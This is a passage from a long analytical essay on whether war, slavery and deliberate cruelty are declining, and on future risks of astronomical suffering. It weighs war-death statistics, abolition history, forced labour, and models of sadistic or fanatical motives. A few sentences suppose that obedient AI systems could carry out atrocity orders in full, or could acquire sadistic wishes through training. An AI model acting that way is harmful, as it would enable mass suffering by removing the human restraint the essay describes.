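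Suppose that the next 80 years bring 20 more such wars and that the danger has not changed. Each war has a 1 in 25 chance of killing at least 6.25 million people, so the chance that none of them does is (24/25)^20, or 44%. If the danger had halved, to 1 in 50 for each war, that chance would be 67%. Someone who started out thinking that the two possibilities were equally likely should therefore be only about 60% confident, after 80 years without a war that large, that the danger had halved. If the danger had not changed, it would take 74 wars, or almost 300 years, for the chance of seeing none that large to fall below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

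Estimates from real wars are close to the exponent in this example. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports the equivalent of a tail exponent of 0.53, and *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reports the equivalent of 0.67. Taken literally, any exponent of 1 or less implies that the average war is infinitely large. A war can't kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb cap deaths at the world's population. After scaling past deaths to today's population, they estimate that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the recorded average. The record probably understates the danger because it is too short to include the worst possible conflicts.

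Escalation helps explain why the distribution of war sizes has such a heavy tail. Clauset and colleagues found that in conflicts since 1946, the number of deaths was about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall to a tenth. A war that starts with 1,000 deaths a year and escalates tenfold twice is killing 100,000 people a year. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, but wars between states can keep escalating.

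### Is the Long Peace just luck?

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, including the violence of Stalin's and Mao's regimes. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously, so a few decades without one is weak evidence of a decline. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in how often large conflicts have begun since 1500.

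Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, object that Cirillo and Taleb refused to let other researchers examine the data. They also point out that a test of the whole period can miss a recent change. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 500 times, then secretly swaps it for one that lands heads 30% of the time and flips that 65 times. Anyone who looked at all 565 flips together would probably conclude that the coin had been close to fair throughout.

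Clauset avoided both problems by using a public dataset of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and examining the period after the Second World War began. Large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, started once every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset then simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, and most contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one.

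Clauset calculates that, if the risk is constant, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years. The current pattern would have to continue for about another century to become statistically significant. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but thinks any change can't have been dramatic.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He estimates that if humanity keeps fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one in the next 100 years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). Such a war would kill at least 70 million people. Clauset's estimate is higher but is for a smaller war, so the two are compatible.

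Braumoeller also counted how often states start conflicts. Apart from jumps during the world wars, the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). Pinker replied in National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike* that such counts mix up warning shots with wars that kill many people. This is a fair objection to the count, but it doesn't affect the estimates of how large wars become.

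Braumoeller's criticisms of Pinker's evidence are harder to dismiss. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that one of Pinker's graphs came from an unpublished conference paper with six graphs, and that the other five didn't show war declining. Pinker also had no formal test to tell a real trend from chance.

### The case for a change around 1950

Failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed. Spagat and van Weezel note that the data are also compatible with wars of more than 5 million battle deaths having become extremely rare after 1945, since no war since then has come near that size. When they included civil wars, measured deaths per 100,000 people in the world, and tested for a change in 1950 instead of 1945, they could reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed.

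Clauset thinks dividing war deaths by world population is misleading. It assumes, for example, that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Because the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline. The division makes sense for Spagat and van Weezel's question, which is how likely a randomly chosen person is to die in a war. Absolute numbers matter more for predicting the total amount of suffering.

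*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and also found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. *Pi-Change* (2026) supports a decline in the deadliness of large conflicts over the past 80 years, although the researchers set their algorithm in advance to treat 1914 and 1939 as likely turning points.

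The choice of dataset also matters. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that the dataset Clauset and Braumoeller used makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. Before 1920 it includes only states that Britain and France recognised, and it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. With a broader list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that new wars became much less frequent after 1950. They think the superpowers learned from the Korean War of 1950–53 to keep their wars limited.

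This is the best statistical evidence for a real decline, and together with the history of the Cold War it makes luck alone a less likely explanation. But it mostly concerns how often wars start. Fewer wars make a giant one less likely, though any war that does start may still escalate.

Most of these studies also count only soldiers killed in battle. The list of 252 wars records about 100,000 deaths for the Taiping Rebellion, though historians think tens of millions of people died in it. Battle deaths also exclude the victims of the Holocaust and of the Great Leap Forward famine, which happened during the Long Peace. The studies could therefore be right about war and still provide very little evidence about mass killing.

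### Deaths in 2025

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker argued that the Long Peace was probably more than luck because rich countries had shortened military service, stopped planning wars against each other and given up conquering territory. He listed a Russian invasion of Europe among the wars that had become less likely, but about ten years later Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

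Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), an annual summary of conflict data. This was up from 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700. Uppsala's researchers counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since their records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, also a record.

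Deliberate killings of civilians rose even faster, from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, the highest number since the Rwandan genocide in 1994, as Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict trends*. The main reason was the massacre after a paramilitary group captured one Sudanese city, El Fasher. A single event changed the world total for the year, just as one war dominates the century in the example.

Proto Thema's *Are we living in the worst era in human history* (2025) quotes Pinker as saying that recent wars had erased 30 years of progress, but that the world was still doing better than between the 1950s and the 1980s. The wars of 2025 killed about 3 in every 100,000 people in the world, compared with around 530 in every 100,000 each year during the Second World War, if that war killed 73 million in total. The 73 million includes many deaths from hunger and disease, which Uppsala's figures leave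 out. The recent rise shows that the decline can partly reverse, but we can't infer from it whether the risk of another world war has changed.

### Why did Britain give up the slave trade?

The end of legal slavery depended much less on luck, because governments passed laws against it and enforced them. Britain was the leading slave-trading nation of the late eighteenth century. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

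In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that British abolitionists succeeded mainly because slavery had lost most of its economic value to Britain. In his account, profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, but the sugar islands declined after American independence. Their soil was worn out, and their sugar was so expensive that they needed protective tariffs to sell it in Britain. Manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer had much reason to defend the planters.

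The historian Seymour Drescher disputed in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave colonies were already in economic decline when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. In the years before the ban, the colonies accounted for a larger share of British trade than they had before the American Revolution. Britain had also just captured fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana, where planters wanted many more captives. The serious decline came after the ban, when the planters could no longer buy them. Traders from other countries took more than 3 million people from Africa after 1807, mainly to Brazil and Cuba, so the trade was probably still profitable.

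Drescher attributes abolition largely to public pressure. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, though few of them could vote. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain by overthrowing it in Haiti and later by rebelling in Jamaica in 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation.

Britain then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign against the trade and an average of 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years. That is more than twice the share the United Nations asks rich countries to give in foreign aid. The estimate includes damage to Britain's sugar colonies and trade as well as naval spending, so it depends on guesses about how the economy would have developed without the campaign.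 But even half that amount would be a large sacrifice, and would count against the claim that Britain was giving up something worthless.

Williams's explanation works better for 1833, when the sugar colonies were in trouble. Planters' interests also shaped the terms of emancipation, since Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. Drescher has the better evidence for 1807. Many British people were willing to give up some income to end a cruelty that their country profited from.

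The abolitionists' motives may have been less universal than they sound. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the most committed abolitionists were religious Dissenters who saw slavery as part of their own society's moral corruption, and who had enough influence in a closely divided Parliament to get their way. If so, abolition depended on an unusual political opportunity as well as on sympathy for enslaved people.

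### Forced labour after abolition

In his reply to Taleb, Pinker says that slavery and torture follow very different statistics from war, and that nobody would expect "a sudden, massive, unpredictable jump" in slave auctions. ISIS later sold thousands of Yazidi women and girls in Iraq and Syria, starting in 2014. These sales began suddenly, but they were few compared with those of the Atlantic slave trade.

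State forced labour, which doesn't require a slave market, has risen sharply on a far larger scale. More people passed through Stalin's camps and colonies in 25 years than slave ships took from Africa in over three centuries, though most of the prisoners eventually left. The historian Mark Spoerer estimates that Nazi Germany made roughly 12 million foreigners work for it during the Second World War.

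Torture came back under Stalin, long after European courts had given it up. Laws against slavery and torture restrain private owners and ordinary judges better than they restrain a dictator who controls the police.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour, meaning involuntary work under threat of a penalty, on any given day in 2021. Private employers were exploiting 17.3 million of them, 6.3 million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation, and states were forcing 3.9 million to work. The total was 2.7 million higher than the agency's estimate for 2016. In 2024 the agency put the yearly profits from forced labour in the private economy at $236 billion.

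Around 1860, landowners in Russia held about 23 million serfs, and slaveholders in the United States held almost 4 million people. These roughly 27 million people made up more than 2% of the world's population, whereas the 27.6 million estimated to be in forced labour in 2021 made up about 0.35%. Serfdom, slavery and modern forced labour differ in many ways, and the 1860 figure leaves out slavery in Brazil, Africa and Asia. The comparison still suggests that the risk to any one person has fallen a great deal, while the number of people in coerced labour may not have fallen nearly as much.

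### Does progress make suffering inefficient?

One argument is that laziness will keep the decline going even if people don't become kinder. Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, quotes a version that Ben West published in 2017. West argues that people are more lazy than cruel, so they cause suffering only when it saves them effort. He concludes that people will move towards methods that involve less suffering as technology improves, because the most efficient methods don't seem to involve any.

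West gives factory farming and slavery as examples. People keep animals in cruel conditions because this is the easiest way to get cheap meat, but growing meat without an animal may become easier. Slaveholders forced people to plough fields because no machine could do it, but a machine can plough without being conscious.

Buhler replies that machines outperform enslaved people and working animals because bodies are weak, get tired and need food, not because they suffer. Farmers would have replaced horses with tractors even if horses felt nothing. Suffering and inefficiency have gone together so far because all the beings that people have exploited had such bodies. A digital mind could suffer without having these limits, and efficiency would then give nobody a reason to replace it.

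A reader objected that suffering does limit production, since farm animals in bad enough conditions get sick or die. Buhler answered that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs, which a farmer would have to meet even if the animals felt nothing, and the reader agreed.

West replied that efficient ways to sort a list don't seem to involve suffering, and that an algorithm that suffered while sorting would probably be slower. West didn't know whether this holds for more complex tasks, but would be surprised if anyone were more than 90% confident that it doesn't. Buhler conceded that suffering may be a poor way to motivate an algorithm, but thought some tasks might need a mind that can suffer, such as experiments that study suffering. By then West had become more worried that suffering could be useful. For example, the most efficient way to make an agent pursue a goal might be to make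 it very sad about falling short.

Abolition is weak support for the argument from laziness, because slavery ended in the United States and the British Caribbean before machines could do the work of enslaved people. In the United States, the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, made slavery more profitable by letting planters sell much more of the crop, and the enslaved population kept growing until the Civil War. Machines took over most cotton picking only in the mid-twentieth century. In the British Caribbean, many planters responded to emancipation by bringing in indentured labourers from India, because they still needed people to cut cane by hand.

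West also argued, and Buhler tentatively accepts, that technology makes suffering easier to avoid and that most people are willing to make a small effort to avoid it. Abolition fits this argument better. Britain was growing richer as it industrialised, so it could more easily afford to suppress the slave trade. But enslaved people also helped to persuade others to act by rebelling, escaping and publishing accounts of what had happened to them, and a digital mind might be unable to do any of these things.

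The history of slavery can't settle the disagreement about efficiency, because every enslaved person could suffer and also needed food and rest. To separate the effects of these two traits, we would need to observe workers who can suffer but never tire.

Farmed chickens come a little closer to such a test. In the twentieth century, vitamin D supplements allowed farmers to keep chickens indoors all their lives, and antibiotics made it easier to crowd them together. Both overcame a limit of the birds' bodies, and farmers used them to raise far more chickens in worse conditions. The tractor spared horses because it replaced them, whereas the supplements made it cheaper to use chickens.

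## Would deliberate suffering grow with far greater power?

Few farmers who used new technology to crowd chickens together wanted the birds to suffer, but people who do want others to suffer could use new technology too. Baumann hopes that sadists will be rare and that law and social pressure will restrain them, but thinks new inventions could multiply the harm they do. Althaus and Baumann worry about sadistic rulers in particular, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises similar concerns about fanatics.

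### The argument from technological control

Taken together, these writers argue roughly as follows:

1. As technology improves, accidents and nature cause less of the world's suffering, so what happens depends more on what powerful agents want.
2. Some agents want others to suffer for its own sake.
3. Some of these agents will control substantial resources.
4. New technology will free them from limits that held back past perpetrators.

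If all this is true, people could one day deliberately cause suffering on a far larger scale than any past regime did. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the stronger claim that agential s-risks plausibly account for most of the suffering we should expect in the future.

The claim about control is only partly convincing. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) argues that accidents are particularly likely when huge numbers of people use advanced technology, because nobody can foresee all the effects. Control doesn't prevent suffering as a by-product either, since chicken farmers control almost everything about their birds' lives and the birds still suffer. As control grows, more suffering may become a matter of choice, but people can choose it out of indifference as well as cruelty.

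Past perpetrators usually needed a state. The fanaticism essay argues that one person or a small group could do as much harm without a state if they had obedient AI systems far more capable than people.

They also needed helpers, some of whom did less than they were told, like the policemen who spared infants at Józefów. Machines might carry out such orders in full unless their makers had designed them to refuse. Giving the order could also become easier. A footnote in the essay suggests that it might take no more thought than answering a survey question, and compares this with the bombing of Hiroshima, where the bomber's crew probably could not have killed the city's people by hand. Milgram's results support this, since fewer participants continued to the highest shock level when they had to touch the learner.

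Finally, death limited how long victims could suffer and how long rulers could stay in power. The medical unit at S-21 could keep a prisoner alive for another interrogation, but not indefinitely. If people learned to run human minds on computers, death might no longer limit suffering. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin using such technology to rule forever, with nobody left to restrain them. Nobody has run a human mind on a computer, and we don't know whether such a mind could suffer, so this is the most speculative part of the argument.

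### Which motives scale?

More power doesn't automatically mean more harm. We can write the harm that an agent deliberately causes in a year as

*H* = *R* × *s* × *e*

where *R* is the resources the agent controls, *s* is the share spent on making others suffer, and *e* is the suffering that each unit of resources produces. A motive scales if *H* grows roughly in proportion to *R*. This requires *s* to stay about the same as the agent gets richer.

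Suppose that one unit of resources can either support one person for a year or pay for tormenting one victim for a year. If we count harm in victims, *e* is 1. Now compare three rulers:

- A sadist enjoys other people's pain but has had enough once there are 1,000 victims.
- An insecure ruler torments people to prevent a revolt, and needs to do this less as control becomes more secure.
- A retributivist thinks that 1% of people deserve to suffer, however many people there are.

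The table shows how many victims each has at any one time, with the share of resources spent on tormenting them in brackets:

| People the ruler's resources could support | Sadist | Insecure ruler | Retributivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 (0.01%) | 200,000 (2%) | 100,000 (1%) |
| 1 billion | 1,000 (0.0001%) | 50,000 (0.005%) | 10 million (1%) |
| 100 billion | 1,000 (0.000001%) | 10,000 (0.00001%) | 1 billion (1%) |

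The insecure ruler has the most victims in the smallest country, but in the largest, the retributivist has 100,000 times as many as the insecure ruler. The motive that did the most harm in the past might therefore matter little in a much larger civilisation.

Real people may not fit these types. The insecure ruler behaves as Kalyvas's theory of civil war predicts, but Stalin ordered his worst terror after his rivals had lost. A ruler who never feels safe, or who keeps finding what Arendt called "objective enemies", might keep devoting the same share of his resources to repression, in which case the suffering caused by this motive would also grow with his power.

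The sadist's harm can still grow with time. With 1,000 victims at any moment, a 40-year reign causes 40,000 years of torment, but a million-year reign causes a billion years. If he competed with a rival to have more victims, he might also never have enough.

The suffering caused by retributivism grows only if more and more people are judged guilty. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer horribly, which he says he would never want to act on. A wish like this concerns one man, so it would not lead to more victims in a larger population. The fanaticism essay treats people who would punish anyone who disagrees with them as a greater danger. It also describes "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments and finding new enemies, as in Mao's Cultural Revolution.

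Under endless punishment, the number of people being punished would grow with every new sentence, because nobody would ever leave. If each generation is the same size and 1% of it is punished endlessly, then after 100 generations the number being punished equals a whole generation. By contrast, a regime that wants its enemies dead runs out of victims unless it names new enemies.

Cheaper methods of causing suffering, which raise *e*, don't necessarily increase the harm. If tormenting someone cost a tenth as much, a sadist who wanted exactly 1,000 victims would save money, but one with a fixed budget could torment ten times as many people.

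### Can a weak wish take over?

Great wealth could also change *s*. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people with different values can reach a good future together, points out that people usually benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves. Once they are rich enough, they should therefore spend most extra money on whichever wish takes the most money to satisfy. Forethought considers this as a reason to hope that rich people will become more altruistic, but the same reasoning applies to a wish to punish.

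Suppose that someone gets a benefit of 1,000,000 × ln(*x*) from spending *x* on themselves, and a benefit of 1 from each unit they spend on punishing the guilty. Another unit spent on themselves is worth 1,000,000/*x*, which is more than 1 until *x* reaches 1 million. After that, they spend everything on punishment:

| Total resources | Spent on themselves | Spent on punishment | Share spent on punishment |
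|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 999 million | 99.9% |

Anyone who knew this person only when they had 500,000 would see no sign that they wanted to punish people. If many people have such wishes, those wishes could look harmless in the historical record because nobody has been rich enough to act on them.

But people have other wishes that are hard to satisfy. If this person also got a benefit of 2 from each unit spent on making others happy, they would spend nothing on punishment at any level of wealth. Forethought also mentions that some people might want to own ever more galaxies or fill them with shrines to themselves.

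There is a little evidence that rich people don't behave this way in practice. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If billionaires spend so little on altruism, even much richer people might not spend most of their money on a weak wish to punish. Fanatics could be different, because their wish isn't weak. The fanaticism essay quotes Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that fanaticism "is never glutted".

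### MacAskill's asymmetry

The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. He thinks even the worst atrocities were typically a means to something else or a side effect, and that sadists may also have wanted to keep power and show their status. He concludes that "eutopia is much more likely than anti-eutopia", his terms for the best and worst possible futures.

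Much of the historical record supports him. Slave traders wanted money, and the interrogators at S-21 wanted confessions. But a retributivist doesn't think deserved suffering is bad. Someone who built a hell for the guilty would believe they were doing good, so the asymmetry gives us no reason to expect such people to be rare.

Persson and Savulescu accept the asymmetry. They reason that if people respond differently to something like pleasure, some other property must explain the difference. For the retributivist, that property is the victim's guilt. Whether MacAskill's optimism is justified therefore depends partly on how many people believe that some wrongdoers deserve extreme suffering. A substantial minority in the survey on creating hell said they believed this.

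The asymmetry is also better evidence about the balance of good and bad than about the amount of bad. Suppose people use 10% of all resources to do good for its own sake and only 0.01% to cause suffering for its own sake. If total resources were a billion times greater than today's, that 0.01% would still be 100,000 times all the resources people have now.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today. If civilisation lasts much longer, there could be millions, billions or trillions for each one. If one future person in 10,000 fell into the hands of someone who wanted them to suffer, there would be about 800 million victims on the low estimate. With a million future people for every person alive today, there would be 800 billion, a hundred times the present population.

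Persson and Savulescu also reply that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost anyone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many. A hellish future could therefore result from mistakes or from people pursuing small benefits for themselves and those close to them. This is a good objection to MacAskill's optimism, but it supports concern about incidental s-risks, not the claim that most future suffering will be deliberate.

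Suppose that people spend half of all resources on digital workers who suffer mildly, and 0.01% on deliberate torment. The torment would have to cause 5,000 times as much suffering per unit of resources to add up to the same total. That might be possible, because someone who wants suffering can look for the most intense kind. But we don't know how much digital workers would suffer, if at all, so we have little basis for saying which total would be greater.

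### Conquerors who only want control

Critics who cite the Mongols attribute atrocities to differences in power, regardless of what the powerful believe. They add that the early Mongol Empire tolerated different religions and that European colonisers also had material motives.

A conqueror mainly wants to increase *R*. He may massacre one city to frighten the next into surrender, but once everyone has submitted, he gains little from further cruelty and *s* can fall towards zero. A pure conqueror would therefore be unlikely to cause an agential s-risk, though he might cause an incidental one by working his subjects to exhaustion.

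Defenders of the argument reply that the outcome depends on the winner's values. They point out that from about 1990 to 2015 the United States had the greatest lead in power of any modern state, yet wars between states killed relatively few people. The example is weaker evidence about atrocities, because the same period includes the Rwandan genocide.

The critics answer that nobody can guarantee a powerful agent's values will stay the same, so dividing power is safer than hoping for a kind ruler. This is a strong point even if conquerors don't want to torment anyone, because a conqueror's empire can outlast him and his successor may want to use it to punish people.

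### Would rivals intervene or trade?

Other countries have stopped some of the worst regimes. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, and the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. The fanaticism essay notes that protests at home brought down neither regime, and that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died.

But the countries that intervened were mostly defending themselves. The Khmer Rouge had attacked Vietnamese villages, and Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. The essay suggests that the United States might never have entered the Second World War if Japan had not attacked it. A cruel regime that left its neighbours alone might therefore survive. North Korea has survived with an economy of only about $30 billion, partly because it could do terrible damage to anyone who attacked it.

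Distances between stars, or new weapons, might protect future regimes even better. Outsiders may also have less reason to act if the victims are digital minds, because they may doubt that these minds can suffer. In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that advanced AI would leave power divided among several actors. Such a division would protect most people from any one fanatic, but it could leave a fanatic in permanent control of a small territory.

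Rivals could try to pay for the suffering to stop. Forethought calls this moral trade and gives the example of someone who buys a caged bird to set it free. An agent with only a weak desire for suffering might accept a modest price, but a fanatic would probably refuse.

Even agents willing to trade may gain little from it. If two groups each want to use every available resource to worship a different god, neither can offer the other much.

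Paying people to prevent suffering also gives others a reason to threaten it. In another of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer even though nobody wanted this for its own sake. The fanaticism essay also mentions a risk that agents, to get a better deal, might deliberately make themselves want suffering.

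Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources. Reliable contracts might help, but Forethought is not sure that all the parties would agree to laws against threats, or that such laws would last.

### Buhler on the power of sadists

Even if some motives scale, the people who have them need resources to act on them. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) examines what determines the relative power of sadism, meaning how much influence sadistic agents have compared with everyone else. Buhler's definition of sadistic agents includes retributivists like the one in the table.

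The relative power of sadistic agents depends partly on how many there are. People may develop sadistic wishes because of inborn traits, their upbringing or the ideas around them, and AI systems might develop them through training. The relative power of sadistic agents also depends on whether they see a reason to seek power and how well other people's safeguards keep them from getting it.

Nobody has measured the relative power of sadists, but the fanaticism essay gives figures for fanatics, some of whom would count as sadists. In early 2026, it listed Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the only authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they had about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. If such regimes kept that share of output while the world economy grew 200-fold, they would control as much output as the whole world produces today.

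Fanatics' share of power could also change. Fanatical regimes drive away talented people, as Nazi Germany did with Jewish scientists, and they make enemies easily. But fanatics may be more willing than others to seize power by force.

Buhler considers it very unlikely by default that any agent would create astronomical suffering out of sadism. Trying to prevent it could therefore backfire, because warnings might spread ideas that almost nobody would otherwise have had. Buhler suggests looking for historical data on whether sadism becomes more common when more people know about it.

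Efforts to reduce sadism might also reduce spite, which can be useful. Buhler defines spite as a wish to frustrate what others want, whether or not they suffer. A spiteful person might thwart a machine that had goals but no feelings. A reputation for spite can deter bullies, so Buhler thinks that in some situations we might want to reduce sadism without reducing spite.

Finally, reducing the relative power of sadism might not reduce s-risks. Sadistic agents may have other traits that make them worse at keeping control of the future. Without these agents, more agents might survive and spread, creating more opportunities for conflict. Suppose that sadists' share of resources falls from 1% to 0.5%, but civilisation's total resources grow to three times what they would otherwise have been. Sadists would then control 50% more resources than they otherwise would have. Halving their share reduces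 their resources only if the total less than doubles as a result.

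## How can inference from past atrocities go wrong?

Any estimate of how much power cruel agents will have, or how they will use it, relies partly on evidence from past atrocities. Misreading that evidence can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger of future suffering.

### Studying only the atrocities

Studying only cases where atrocities happened can mislead someone who wants to know why they happen. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates the problem with an example from economics. Many scholars had noticed that fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore kept tight control over workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Among seven East Asian countries, more repression did go with faster growth and accounted for 56% of the variation in it. But in a much larger group of developing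 countries, the figure fell to 7%, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. The scholars had not looked at the many slow-growing countries that also repressed their workers.

The same mistake is possible with fanaticism. Eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 involved fanatics, by the count in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, but this doesn't tell us how often fanatics commit atrocities. Suppose that historians could classify 1,000 past governments:

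| | Mass killing | No mass killing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanatical | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| Not fanatical | 2 | 798 | 800 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Fanatics ran 80% of the governments that committed mass killings, yet only 4% of fanatical governments committed one. Bayes' rule connects the two percentages:

P(killing | fanatical) = P(fanatical | killing) × P(killing) ÷ P(fanatical) = 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.04

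Suppose that 200 of 1,000 governments are fanatical, and that ten of the 1,000 commit mass killings, eight of them fanatical. A mass killing is then 16 times as likely under a fanatical government (4% against 0.25%). But if 800 of the governments had been fanatical, the same ten cases would mean a 1% risk for both kinds of government. Someone who studied only the ten mass killings couldn't tell which of these was true, because they wouldn't know how many governments were fanatical overall.

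The remedy is to also study places where no atrocity happened. In an interview with The Fletcher Forum (2016), Straus said that theories built only by comparing genocides with one another would predict far more genocides than there are. He therefore compared African countries that had a genocide with others that did not. One restraint he found was some leaders' view of their country as a home for several ethnic groups. Staniland, reviewing Straus's book *Making and Unmaking Nations*, adds that in Straus's account dangerous ideas lead to genocide only when events give leaders a reason to escalate.

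Even a good warning sign can produce mostly false alarms if the outcome is rare. Harff's model flagged 74% of the genocides in her data and 27% of the other cases. About half of its warnings were correct, but 28% of the upheavals in her data led to genocide. If a model with the same error rates were used on countries of which only 1% were heading for genocide, a flagged country's chance of genocide would be under 3%.

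Some of the cases without an atrocity were near misses. Harff's model wrongly predicted a genocide in Indonesia when Suharto's regime collapsed in the late 1990s. Harff thinks genocidal killing would have resumed in East Timor in 1999 if other countries had not intervened.

### Suffering that death tolls miss

North Korea is not among the 37 genocides and politicides on Harff's list, although she codes its ideology as exclusionary. In a table like the one above, it could easily count as a fanatical government that did no great harm.

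The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 314 victims and witnesses for *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025). It reports that over 40% of the population was undernourished and that everyone has to attend weekly self-criticism sessions. In recent years the government has put thousands of orphans and street children to work in coal mines and other dangerous places. In 2014 the United Nations estimated that four camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, and said that the authorities deliberately starved them to control and punish them.

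Death tolls don't measure suffering, which is what s-risks are about. A camp that holds 100,000 people for 30 years causes 3 million years of imprisonment. If soldiers kill a million people, each after a day of terror, the victims suffer for a total of about 2,700 years. The massacre may still be the worse crime, because it takes decades of life from each victim and leaves families to grieve. But a dataset of deaths could leave out the camp, even though the camp is more like the futures that worry writers on s-risks, in which victims stay alive.

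A better measure than the death toll would multiply the number of victims by how long and how intensely they suffer. Nobody can measure intensity precisely, but even a crude scale would rank North Korea far higher than its death toll does. The evidence would still have gaps, because OHCHR depends heavily on people who have escaped, and far fewer have done so since the government tightened the border in 2020. Satellite images show that at least four political prison camps are still operating, but they can't confirm that guards have become slightly less violent, as some former detainees of other prisons told OHCHR.

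### Reading motives from results

The more a victim suffers, the more tempting it is to assume that the perpetrator enjoyed it. In Leopold's Congo, some soldiers cut off hands to account for their cartridges, so the severed hands alone don't prove sadism. Behaviour is good evidence of a motive when we would rarely see it without that motive.

Identical injuries could be weak or strong evidence of sadism, depending on what the perpetrators were ordered to do. Suppose that 2% of soldiers are sadists and that 90% of sadists would mutilate people. If 30% of other soldiers would also do it to satisfy an officer, only about 6% of the soldiers who mutilate someone are sadists. If officers forbid mutilation and only 1% of the other soldiers do it anyway, about 65% are sadists. Killings by the Helmbrechts guards who killed Jewish prisoners against orders are therefore much better evidence of hatred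 than killings by soldiers under orders.

Inferring intent from results has similar limits. Harff treats a persistent pattern of actions that destroys a group as evidence that the authorities are responsible. She also looks for signs of intent, such as hate propaganda or repression far out of proportion to anything the opposition did. These are sensible ways to tell a genocide from the general violence of a civil war, but they can't show whether the leaders wanted the group to suffer or just wanted it gone. Even the intent to destroy can be doubtful, as Harff says of the Iraqi army's attacks on Kurds in 1963.

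Ruling out sadism whenever cruelty was useful would also be a mistake. An interrogator who enjoys hurting people may get the confessions his superiors want, and the files would look the same whether or not he enjoyed it.

### Inflated tolls and missing victims

Writers long repeated that Europe had executed nine million witches, a figure Nazi propagandists used against the Catholic Church. It goes back to Gottfried Christian Voigt, an official in the German town of Quedlinburg. In 1784 he took a small number of executions from the town's records, assumed that all of Europe had killed witches at a similar rate for eleven centuries, and arrived at 9,442,994. Most historians now think the true number was between 40,000 and 60,000. Voigt's sample came from the worst period of the trials, in the part of Europe with the most executions.

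Governments have reasons to exaggerate an enemy's crimes. The Vietnamese-backed government that replaced the Khmer Rouge claimed that about 3.3 million people had died under Khmer Rouge rule, but most later demographic studies put the number between about 1.5 and 2.2 million. Harff gives a range of 1.9 to 3.5 million for Cambodia and warns that some figures on her list are "little more than guesses".

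False stories can also make people disbelieve true ones. In 1917 British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat, and the British government later accepted that this was untrue. In 1943 a senior British intelligence official who doubted reports of gas chambers in Poland compared them with the 1917 story.

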